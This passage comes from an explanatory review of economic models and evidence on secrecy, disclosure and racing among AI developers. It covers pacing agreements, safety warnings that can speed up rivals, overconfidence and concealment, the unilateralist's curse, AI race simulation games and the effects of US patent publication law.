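Pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 5, or five years of profit at the current rate. For secret racing, r − α + βg happens to be zero with these numbers, and the long expression reduces to

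B(L) = 6.667 − 2.667e^(−0.15L).

| Deployment lag | Value of secretly racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 year | 4.37 | 5.00 |
| 2 years | 4.69 | 5.00 |
| 3.1 years | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 years | 5.41 | 5.00 |

Pacing therefore holds for lags of up to about 3.1 years. At that limit, the cheat's lead equals roughly a year and a half of full-speed work, and the cheat earns 37% more than it would in an even race.

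Small changes in the hazard change this limit greatly. With a hazard of 0.12, pacing holds only up to a lag of about 1.1 years, and with 0.18 it holds up to about 7.1 years. Developers act on their own estimate of the hazard, so one that underestimates it may start racing at a lag where a developer with a more accurate estimate would not. Recorded lags at real companies, such as OpenAI's six months with GPT-4, are far shorter than 3.1 years, but that comparison offers no reassurance because the model's numbers are invented.

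Fudenberg and Koh infer that developers can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded assessors, because this shortens the lag.

Two simplifications make their model less realistic. First, they assume that an unreleased AI system does no harm, whereas METR has argued that theft, misuse and sabotage can all happen before release. Including those dangers would probably make secret racing less attractive to the cheating developer and worse for everyone else. Second, they count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. As they note, developers that also cared about the public's losses would find it easier to keep pacing.

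### Stopping when nobody can tell

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms, each of which advances at full speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Once the danger is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other does too.

If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop at a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and follow. If detection is very slow, stopping alone achieves little, because the rival keeps racing long afterward. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium and ends in certain disaster. If detection is quick but imperfect, both firms eventually stop, though each would prefer to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first.

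The paper then adds distrust by having each firm suspect that its rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is very low, the firms always race to disaster, and when it is high, two rational firms very rarely do. Between these levels, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible equilibria, and faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm that will soon learn of its rival's stop loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, so the equilibrium in which both stop immediately can break down. That equilibrium returns if detection becomes faster still. A modest improvement in monitoring between wary competitors could therefore do harm that a larger improvement would not.

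### Safety warnings that speed up rivals

A developer may also have to decide whether to disclose a danger when doing so would hint at how far ahead the developer is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview as a motivating case. The announcement alerted defenders to a threat, but it also showed rivals that Anthropic had built something powerful.

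In Ding's model, a developer finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability and either warns the public or stays silent. A warning proves that the danger is real and lets defenders reduce it, but does not disclose how advanced the developer's research is. A rival treats the warning as evidence that the research is advanced, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects. It then keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up. The rival gains more from speeding up if the developer has reached a milestone but the rival still has a chance of catching up.

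An example, again with illustrative numbers, shows how each side's choice depends on the other's. Suppose 60% of the developers with dangerous findings are advanced (q = 0.6), and the rival gains from pursuit only if it thinks the chance that the developer is advanced is above 40% (u = 0.4). Warning raises a developer's payoff by b = 2.3, which includes the lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Pursuit lowers an advanced developer's payoff by K_H = 3 and any other developer's by K_L = 1, because an advanced developer has a more valuable lead to lose. Preparing a warning also lowers the developer's payoff, by an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and C = 10 across cases. If a warning triggers pursuit with probability x, the share of developers who warn is (b − K_H x)/C among advanced developers and (b − K_L x)/C among the others.

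If the rival never pursued, all developers would warn equally often. Advanced developers would then send 60% of the warnings, and the rival would want to pursue. If it always pursued, advanced developers would lose 3 to gain 2.3 and would all stay silent, so the rival would have no reason to react to the warnings that remained. The stable outcome lies between these extremes. Ding's formula for the probability of pursuit is x = b/b†, where

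b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 3 + 1.6 = 4.6.

A warning therefore triggers pursuit half the time. Advanced developers warn in (2.3 − 1.5)/10 = 8% of cases and the others in (2.3 − 0.5)/10 = 18%. Among 1,000 developers with dangerous findings, 48 of the 600 advanced ones warn, and so do 72 of the other 400. Advanced developers thus send 40% of the warnings, the share at which the rival is indifferent between pursuing and not pursuing.

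So the developers furthest ahead are the most likely to keep a dangerous finding to themselves, which is another form of the selection problem. Anyone who judged the field's progress from published warnings would underestimate it.

Paying developers to report doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a government reward raises b to 3.45. Advanced developers now warn in 12% of cases and others in 27%, so warnings rise by half. The chance that each warning triggers pursuit also rises by half, to 75%, so total pursuit rises to 2.25 times its earlier level. Advanced developers still send 40% of the warnings. An official who checked only the number of warnings and the share from advanced developers would think the reward had worked well.

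The value of the extra warnings depends on how they affect the risk of an accident. In Ding's numerical illustration, a warning lets defenders cut that risk by three percentage points, while pursuit raises it by four. If those figures applied here, each warning would lower the risk by a net one point before the reward. After the reward, with pursuit three quarters of the time, a warning would have no net effect on the risk.

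Ding proves that without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce expected accident risk. A developer that would suffer in the accident warns only if the help to defenders outweighs the danger from pursuit. The proof fails if pursuit endangers people whose losses the developer ignores, which is a serious limitation for a technology that could harm the whole public.

If developers had to publish every dangerous finding, there would be no selection, but the rival in the example would know that 60% came from advanced developers and would pursue every time. Confidential reports avoid this if they don't leak. Ding considers supplementing public warnings with a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders. In the paper's illustration, this cuts the rate of pursuit per public warning from about 61% to 8% and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The result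 favours the split between public and confidential reporting that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

Evidence that AI companies respond this way is limited. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That is a clear case of pursuit, but rumours of success prompted it rather than a safety warning. Ding concedes that public records cannot show whether the Mythos Preview announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Anthropic also published test results with its warning, so rivals did not have to infer the model's strength from the danger alone.

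### When a revealed lead makes rivals give up

In Ding's model, a rival that learns it is behind wants to catch up. Other economists have studied races in which such news leads a rival to quit, and Ding describes two recent examples. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing an intermediate breakthrough discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a goal is achievable and that the leader has moved further ahead. Proof that the goal is achievable encourages a rival, while the wider lead discourages it, and firms disclose a milestone when the discouragement is stronger.

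Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, found that a firm reveals its breakthrough only if its rival has not made one and research is expensive. A rival in that position still has a lot of expensive research to do, so it has good reason to stop. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, found that announcing a success deters a follower unless the announcement makes the follower too optimistic about its own research.

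The rival's decision depends on how much extra effort would improve its chances. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and speeding up costs $10 billion. If the leader is six months ahead, speeding up might raise the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 40%. That increase is worth $20 billion, so the rival speeds up. If the leader is three years ahead, the same effort might raise the chance from 1% to 3%, which is worth only $2 billion, so the rival gives up. Ding makes the same point about the model of warnings. If nobody could overtake an advanced developer, news of its progress would discourage the rival, so advanced developers would have a reason to disclose their progress instead of staying silent.

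Drug companies face a similar decision when a competitor reports a successful trial. Zhang (2024) studied this decision in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, using data on individual clinical trials. Zhang reasoned that an interim success could either deter or encourage other firms, depending on the competitors' strength in the race. Drug trials have public registers and fixed stages, so a company can usually tell how far behind it is, whereas an AI developer has to guess.

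A developer that hopes to scare off its rivals also has a reason to exaggerate its progress, but the exaggeration may not work. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles made the Soviet lead look large, and the United States raced anyway. A rival is deterred only if it believes that it cannot catch up and that it can live with losing, and the United States believed neither.

### Which assumptions decide the result

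The models reach different conclusions about openness partly because competitors can do different things with the information. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can use knowledge of its rival's capability only to decide how many corners to cut. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, each developer can make its own restraint depend on its rival's, so seeing the rival's work allows it to hold back. Openness between close competitors can therefore be harmful when they have no agreement but essential once they have one. The type of information also matters. To keep an agreement, a developer needs to know whether its rival is racing, which an assessor could report without revealing which methods worked.

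Announcing a lead provokes rivals to pursue it if they can still contest it and deters them otherwise. The current AI race looks more like Ding's model, because the leading developers are close enough for an announcement to make catching up seem worthwhile. This could change if automating AI research let one company pull far ahead. Rival companies might then give up, but governments and foreign states might be even less willing to accept that company's lead than they would be now.

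Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, also find that excessively large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing the discoveries they make along the way. If advanced AI brings the enormous profits its developers expect, they would have more reason to keep those discoveries secret. Requiring disclosure may not help, however. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races*, study firms that compete to be first to invest in a risky project, each with its own evidence about whether the project is any good. They find that policies promoting disclosure by all firms equally may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

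The models also make different assumptions about how bad a disaster is compared with losing. For Armstrong and colleagues, a rival's victory is at worst as bad as a disaster and at best as good as winning, so a team always has something to gain from taking some risk in a close race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the harm from a disaster to be far greater than the benefit of winning. When the harm is great enough, two self-interested states both prefer to pause. Pausing makes sense under a wider range of conditions when it is uncertain whether anyone can build the technology. But the model treats the gap between the two states as known, so it cannot show what happens when one of them hides its progress.

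Finally, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a developer's top speed is fixed, whatever it has built in secret. Secretly automating AI research would break that assumption. Suppose, in the worked example, that hidden AI tools let the cheat advance at twice full speed until its rival finds out L years later, after which both advance at ordinary full speed. Secretly racing is then worth 8e^(0.25L) − 4, which exceeds the value of pacing once the lag reaches just under six months, instead of 3.1 years. This calculation keeps the hazard at 15% a year. If a faster race were also more dangerous, pacing could survive a somewhat longer lag.

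## How overconfidence changes the choice to hide

The models of racing and pacing mostly assume that a developer judges its own position correctly. In practice, a developer has to estimate how dangerous its work is, how far ahead it is and how much outsiders' opinions are worth, and it can be too confident about any of these. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) describes three forms of overconfidence: overestimation (rating one's own performance too highly), overplacement (rating it too highly compared with other people's) and overprecision (being too sure of one's beliefs). A developer that underrates the danger of its own project is overestimating its safety work, and one that overrates its lead is overplacing itself among its rivals. Overrating its judgement against that of outsiders combines overplacement with overprecision.

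### A condition for hiding

Suppose a developer has made an advance and must decide whether to tell officials. Let p be the chance that telling them brings an intervention, such as an order to pause, D the loss the developer expects from that intervention, and G the benefit of disclosing, which might include investment, praise and useful advice. The developer hides the advance when

p × D > G.

The developer estimates all three quantities itself, so a mistake about any of them can change its choice. If officials might find out anyway, p is only the extra chance of intervention that disclosure adds.

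A developer may lose little from an intervention when its project is dangerous, because a pause might prevent a disaster that would ruin the developer too. Suppose a pause would cost the developer $10 billion in delayed products but remove an 8% chance of a disaster that would cost it $100 billion. The pause would save the developer $8 billion on average, leaving a net loss of $2 billion. The table uses invented figures to compare a developer that estimates this risk accurately with three overconfident ones.

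| Developer's belief | p | D | p × D | G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on all counts | 30% | $2 billion | $0.6 billion | $1 billion | Disclose |
| The danger is 2%, not 8% | 30% | $8 billion | $2.4 billion | $1 billion | Hide |
| Its lead is so valuable that a pause would cost $15 billion | 30% | $7 billion | $2.1 billion | $1 billion | Hide |
| Outsiders overreact and give worthless advice | 60% | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion | Hide |

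A developer that underrates the danger expects to lose more from a pause because it thinks the pause would prevent very little. With these figures, it hides the advance if it puts the chance of disaster below about 6.7%. It also expects to lose more if it overrates its lead. A developer that distrusts outsiders thinks they are more likely to intervene when they shouldn't, and it places less value on anything they could teach it.

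A developer that overestimates a narrow lead may announce it to rival companies instead of hiding it, in the mistaken belief that the news will discourage them. The same mistake could also lead the developer to keep quiet with its government.

### Misjudging the danger under a pacing agreement

Underrating the danger also makes agreements to slow down harder to keep. In the worked example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing held up to a deployment lag of about 3.1 years at a hazard, λ, of 0.15. With the example's other values unchanged, the longest lag at which pacing can hold is

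L* = (1/λ) × ln[0.1 / ((λ + 0.1)(1 − 5λ))]

for any hazard from 0.10 up to 0.20. The tolerable lag falls to about 1.1 years for a developer that believes the hazard is 0.12, and to zero for one that believes it is 0.10. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both developers know the hazard, so using the formula for a mistaken belief extends their paper.

Suppose the lag is two years and the hazard is 0.15, but one developer believes it is 0.12. That developer calculates that secretly racing is worth 5.35 years of current profit and pacing is worth 5.00, so it races. Racing is actually worth only 4.69. Its honest rival, which would also have earned 5.00 if both had paced, ends up with about 2.9, because it falls behind for two years and is then exposed to the same disaster. The mistake costs the overconfident developer 0.31 years of profit and its rival about 2.1, so the developer has little financial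 reason to check its estimate.

More transparency would help in this case, since cutting the lag to one year would make pacing worthwhile even for the developer that puts the hazard at 0.12. But a developer that puts the hazard below 0.10 prefers racing even when its rival can see everything it does. An outside assessor would then have to persuade the developer that the hazard is higher, not just report on its progress.

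Overrating safety research can instead make an unsafe agreement look very secure. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because developers give up less growth by keeping to it. Suppose both developers in the example believe that safety work can keep up with 60% of full speed, when it can really manage only 50%. The tolerable lag rises from 3.1 years to about ten. Yet both developers exceed the true safety threshold as soon as they start and face a 15% yearly hazard without realising it. An inspector who checked only whether they were keeping to the agreement would not detect the problem.

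### The unilateralist's curse

A group of developers can act recklessly even if none of them is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each relies on its own estimate of whether the step is a good idea. These estimates will err in both directions, and a single member that overrates the step enough will take it. This resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one that most overestimated the prize's value.

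In their model, each of N agents sees the step's true value, V, plus a random error. F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. One agent wrongly approves a harmful step with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N does so with probability

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to let AI systems direct their own improvement with very little supervision. The step is harmful, with a value of V = −1, and the developers' errors in judging that value are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer wrongly approves the step 16% of the time, and at least one of the five does so 58% of the time. If overconfidence also makes every developer overrate the step by half a standard deviation, these figures rise to 31% and 84%.

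A developer that hides its plans cannot discover that four others considered the same step and rejected it. If the five shared their estimates and acted on the average, they would wrongly go ahead only about 1.3% of the time. If they decided by majority vote, they would do so about 3% of the time.

Sharing helps less when developers make the same mistakes, as they might if they rely on similar tests and read the same research. If any two developers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would still be wrong about 10% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues add that developers may not know who else faces the decision, that they may still disagree after seeing all the same evidence, and that sharing the information may itself be the dangerous step.

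A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It can suppose that every other developer has judged the step more harshly, and go ahead only if its own estimate is high enough to allow for that. For a case in which steps are good as often as they are bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent acting alone should approve anything it rates above zero, while each of two agents should require a rating of at least 0.54, and each of four a rating of at least 1. A forum post called *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw of all agents. But a developer can make this correction only if it has some idea how many others are in its position, which is harder to know when they all work in secret. It must also accept that its own judgement may be wrong, and a developer that overrates its judgement is unlikely to do so.

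The curse can count against openness too. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy. The more people who know a dangerous method, the more likely one of them will decide to publish it. An AI developer could reasonably cite this as a reason not to publish a method.

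Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give up some of their freedom to act alone, for instance by deferring to the law or to a vote. They acknowledge that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, is an awkward case for the principle. Most of the others with access presumably thought he should not leak them, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. One answer they consider is to count the opinions of people outside the group. This matters for AI companies because colleagues who know about a hidden model could vote very differently from the full set of people it might affect.

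### Why a confident developer might disclose

People who are sure they are right often expect evidence to persuade others, which is a reason to disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove a version of this in *Information Validates the Prior*. When two people hold different beliefs but update them correctly, each expects new information to move the other's average belief towards their own, and expects more informative evidence to move it further.

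Suppose a project is either safe or dangerous. The developer puts the chance that it is dangerous at 10%, and a regulator puts it at 50%. A test flags 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of safe ones. A flag would raise the regulator's estimate to 90%, and a pass would lower it to 10%. The developer expects a flag only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, so it expects the regulator's estimate to average

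0.18 × 90% + 0.82 × 10% ≈ 24%.

With a weaker test, which flags 70% of dangerous projects and 30% of safe ones, the developer would expect the regulator's estimate to fall only to 44%. The regulator likewise expects the stronger test to move the developer toward its own view, raising the developer's estimate from 10% to about 26%.

Suppose the regulator intervenes whenever its estimate is above 40%. If it learns about the project and sees no test, it will intervene. If the stronger test comes first, the developer puts the chance of intervention at 18%. A developer that put the danger at 2% would put that chance at about 12%. Underrating the danger therefore has two opposing effects on the disclosure condition, since it increases the loss the developer expects from an intervention but reduces the chance it assigns to one. If the regulator's estimate is correct, the test will flag the project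 half the time, and many confident developers will regret taking it.

The theorem always applies when there are only two possibilities, as in this example. With more than two, it requires technical conditions on how the two people's beliefs differ and how the evidence relates to the truth. Both people must also agree on what each test result means.

Kartik and colleagues use the theorem to show that better tests can reduce voluntary testing. In their model, a company knows more than the market about its product's quality and can pay for a public test. Only companies with good enough private information take the test, so the market thinks well of any company that does. The weakest of these companies gains because the market initially takes it for an average member of the group. A more informative test corrects that mistake more thoroughly, and the weakest company may decide the test is no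 longer worth its cost. AI developers could react the same way to outside safety assessments, in which case a stricter assessor would attract fewer volunteers.

The cost of hiding information also affects how companies respond to one another. An earlier version of the work, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, finds that one party's disclosure can encourage others to disclose when concealment is costly, but can discourage them when disclosure is costly. This suggests that penalties for concealment could encourage disclosure both directly and through companies' responses to one another.

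### When confidence leads to secrecy

Confidence makes a developer secretive only if something stops it from expecting the evidence to settle the matter in its favour. One possibility is that outsiders react before the evidence arrives. In the example, if the test takes six months and the regulator can halt the project within a week, announcing the project would almost certainly get it halted. A developer convinced that the test would vindicate it then has a strong reason to stay quiet until it has the result.

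Kim, Wang and Zhang (2016) argue in *CEO Overconfidence and Stock Price Crash Risk* that an overconfident chief executive believes a failing project will eventually succeed. The executive also believes that early bad news would lead impatient investors to force the company to abandon the project, and so withholds the news for what seems to be the investors' own good. They stress that this can happen without any conflict of interest between the executive and the shareholders. A developer's managers could likewise hide a worrying result from their board while sincerely believing that they were protecting both the company and the public.

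Distrust of outsiders' judgement has a similar effect. A developer that thinks officials will misread a test has no reason to expect even a good test to persuade them. Evidence of safety also doesn't stop rivals from speeding up, and a developer may be unable to prove its case without revealing the methods it wants to protect.

### What happens with overconfident executives

Researchers can use company accounts to study how overconfidence affects what people report, because executives have to publish figures and regulators sometimes show that the figures were wrong. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, examined 49 American companies that had faced accounting cases from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator. They classified 13 of the cases as fraud. The other 36 typically began with a fairly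 small, optimistic misstatement that may not have been deliberate. When the expected profits did not appear, executives then deliberately misstated the accounts by larger and larger amounts to cover the original gap and keep up the trend.

Managers at an AI developer might similarly leave a bad safety result out of a report because they expect the next version of the model to fix the problem. If it doesn't, an honest second report would expose the omission in the first, which would make it harder for them to stop hiding the problem.

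Schrand and Zechman compared the 36 misreporting companies with others of similar size in the same industries. Underlying profits later changed in much the same way in both groups, so the misreporters do not seem to have been merely unlucky. They also seemed more optimistic. Although their performance was declining, only 28% of them cut staff in the first year of misreporting, compared with 40% of the other group. Their executives received less performance-related pay, which some theories link to overconfidence. Other indicators, such as education and gender, did not differ as expected, and Schrand and Zechman describe this part of their evidence as mixed.

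They found clearer results in two larger samples. Among 92 computer hardware and software companies, eight of which had faced an SEC case, the risk of a case was higher when the chief executive earned much more than the next-best-paid executive. A score that also counted how prominently the chief executive's photograph appeared in the annual report gave a similar result. The other sample covered all industries and included 167 companies with cases. One measure of overconfidence there was whether chief executives had kept share options long after they could have cashed them in at a profit. Where data on options existed, 67% of the companies with cases counted as overconfident by this measure, compared with 45% of the observations from other companies.

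These are indirect measures. High relative pay may indicate power as much as confidence, and Schrand and Zechman say they cannot separate the effects of overconfidence from those of weak oversight. The SEC brings cases only against companies it catches, so their samples have the selection problem too. Kaplan and colleagues list several reasons other than overconfidence for keeping options, including tax advantages, company rules and a correct belief that the shares are undervalued. They checked a version of the options measure against detailed interviews with 67 people who later ran public companies. The nine who had held their options longest had received lower ratings for listening and openness to criticism, as one would expect of people who overrate their own judgement. But nine is a very small group, and the interviewers did not rate overconfidence itself.

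Kim and colleagues tested their argument on large American companies between 1993 and 2010. Companies with overconfident chief executives were more likely to suffer share price crashes, which often happen when hidden bad news comes out all at once. The link was stronger where the chief executive dominated the management team, and weaker where the company's accounting rules made it recognise bad news early. But a crash does not prove that anyone hid bad news, because an overconfident executive may instead have kept a failing project going too long.

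Other evidence supports the idea that confident people talk more. Hribar and Yang (2016), in *CEO Overconfidence and Management Forecasting*, found that overconfident chief executives were more likely to publish profit forecasts, although this result was significant for only some of their measures. The forecasts were also too optimistic, gave narrower ranges and were more likely to prove wrong. Jory, Ngo and Susnjara (2025), in *The Effect of CEO Overconfidence on Corporate Disclosures Amid a Pervasive Shock*, studied 3,038 quarterly earnings calls from 2020 and found that overconfident executives sounded less pessimistic about COVID-19's effects on their companies. They discussed the problem, but their tone might have led investors to underrate it.

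These studies concern profits and share prices, on which executives get regular feedback, and none measures how well AI developers judge danger. But they suggest that overconfident executives publicise good news and are slow to admit bad news. An unreleased AI model that is much more capable than earlier ones can be good news to investors and a reason for officials to intervene. An overconfident developer might therefore tell investors how capable the model is and say little to officials about its risks, without thinking it has deceived either group.

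## Experiments and changes in secrecy law

Studies of overconfident executives compare companies that differ in many ways besides confidence. Researchers learn more about secrecy when it becomes easier or harder to hide information, or when more or fewer people can see it, while most other things stay the same. They can create such a change in a laboratory. A new law passed for other reasons can also cause one, and economists call this a natural experiment.

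### What people infer from silence

Economic theory predicts that people will treat silence as bad news. Suppose five developers have tested their models for safety and received scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the safest. Each can publish its true score at no cost or say nothing, and customers know that every developer has a score. If all five said nothing, customers would assume an average score of 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 would publish. Customers would then expect a silent developer to have a score of 2 on average, which gives the developer with a 3 a reason to publish. The developer with a 2 would follow, because customers would now expect a silent developer to have a 1.5 on average. The developer with a 1 would gain nothing by publishing, but its silence would reveal its score. Economists call this unravelling. If it always happened, governments would have little need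 for disclosure laws.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the prediction with a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average.

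In the example with five developers, suppose customers treat silence as a score of 2.4. The developers that scored 1 and 2 now do better by saying nothing, and the other three publish. Unravelling stops partway because customers overrate the silent developers, whose average score is 1.5, by 0.9.

An official who oversees AI companies is probably more like the receivers who got no feedback. If a developer omits a test result from a report, the official may not learn it for years. The theory also requires the receiver to know that the sender has something to disclose. Even a suspicious official can't draw conclusions from a developer's silence about a model that nobody outside the company suspects exists.

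### Simulated AI races

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise in which four teams, playing the United States, China and two technology companies, compete to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Each turn, a team picks up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. A team can also keep its choices secret afterwards, in which case the facilitator works out the results privately.

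Players used this option heavily. In most games, they used underhand tactics in private while criticising other teams' ethics in public. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then continues the work in secret. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Teams rarely prioritised audits, which might have caught the cheating.

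Teams constantly hacked one another, so secret projects did not always stay secret. In quite a few games, a team that had fallen behind launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how much safety mattered, but no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

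These results do not show that secrecy made the players race or cheat, because every team in every game could act secretly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that the company teams almost always raced when all research was public. That suggests openness alone would not have prevented racing, but it isn't a controlled comparison either, because the players decided what to publish. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, building up military strength seemed less destabilising than building up the ability to mount cyberattacks, perhaps because teams had to do the first in public and could often do the second in private. But players also seemed to regard cyberattacks as a less serious breach of norms, so visibility was not the only difference.

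The games are therefore a useful but imperfect baseline for how people behave when they can act in secret. The facilitators designed the game, judged the results of players' moves and later drew the lessons. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or were training to do so. A game also lasts only four or five hours, so a team caught cheating has little time left to face the consequences.

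*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler race, which Domingos and Han had earlier run with human players. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and earns them more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tie. A winner may then lose everything it has earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

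The rules give the following average earnings for a company in a nine-round race, if each company makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe, rival safe | Safe, rival safe | Unsafe, rival unsafe | Safe, rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a company does better by choosing unsafe development whatever its rival does. At 60% it does better by matching its rival, so knowing what the rival is doing becomes valuable. The same is true at 90%, although a company facing an unsafe rival then gains very little by choosing unsafe development too.

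Domingos and Han found no clear difference in how people played at 60% and 90%. In an unplanned analysis, people's later choices were linked to the rival's previous move, whether they were ahead or behind, and their own first move. Pham and colleagues then had seven language models play the race, including versions of it with up to five companies. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could respond very differently to their rivals. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, and giving them the correct arithmetic could change what they did next. Pham and colleagues therefore do not treat the models as substitutes for human players.

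All players, human or machine, could see the current positions and everyone's earlier moves, and their choices stayed hidden only until everyone had chosen. This race therefore provides a baseline for open competition, and *Intelligence Rising* provides one for competition with secrets. Comparing the two would not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the games differ in almost every other way.

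### When the United States published patent applications sooner

A change in US patent law made many applications public earlier. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for a public description of the invention. Until 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average, and never published applications that failed. The American Inventor's Protection Act required applications filed from 29 November 2000 to be published 18 months after filing. Inventors who did not also seek patents abroad could still choose secrecy until the grant. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, warning that early publication would harm inventors.

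Most inventors did not use the exception. In January 2015, New York University's Stern School of Business announced that 93% of applicants had published before receiving a patent. The underlying study covered 1.81 million successful applications from before and after the change. That figure overstates how willing inventors were to publish early, because about half of them had applied abroad and so had no choice. About 85% of those who could choose still accepted early publication. Small American inventors, whom the exception was supposed to protect, chose secrecy 16.9% of the time, compared with 16.4% for large American companies. Applicants in computing and communications chose secrecy about twice as often as those in chemicals.

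Inventors also seem to have published their most important work early. Among patents filed in 2001 without a foreign application, those published early received an average of 11.0 citations from other patents over ten years, compared with 7.8 for those kept secret until the grant. Of the 198 patents from small inventors in the most-cited 1%, only one had stayed secret until the grant.

But these figures exclude the most secretive inventors, who may never apply for a patent. The law also made early publication the default, and inventors who wanted secrecy had to request it when applying. Publication let inventors who later received the patent claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention after the application appeared. It could also attract business partners. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* compares the timing of biomedical licensing deals before and after the Act and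 estimates that licensing delays fell by about ten months on average.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) examines how earlier publication affected later research, using 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003 that each had a European "twin", an application for the same invention. The European office had always published after 18 months, so a change in citations to the US patent but not to its twin probably came from the new law. Because every invention in the sample had a foreign application, none of these inventors could opt out of publication. The study therefore measures the effects of compulsory disclosure, unlike the figures on inventors' choices, which describe voluntary disclosure.

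After the Act, US patents received 14.7% more citations in the ten years following publication and were first cited sooner. Very similar patents became less common, while distant but related ones became more similar. Inventors also abandoned fewer applications. Hegde and colleagues infer that people learned more from one another and duplicated less of one another's work. They also found that companies increased their research spending by 4% for roughly every 16 months by which the law sped up publication in their fields. The journal version, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), estimates that disclosure came about a year and a half earlier on average, rather than the two years given in the working paper.

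The twin comparison depends on American inventors not having already read everything published in Europe. If they had read some of it, the true effect of publication is larger than the estimate. The finding about research spending is less secure because companies have no twins to compare, and fields with long patent delays could have been changing in other ways around 2000. *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019) describes the opposing concern that forced publication helps competitors and shortens an inventor's lead, although the inventor also learns from what competitors publish.

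### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress did almost the reverse and let the patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. An inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, spend up to two years in prison. Any one of four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the office lifted one early. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

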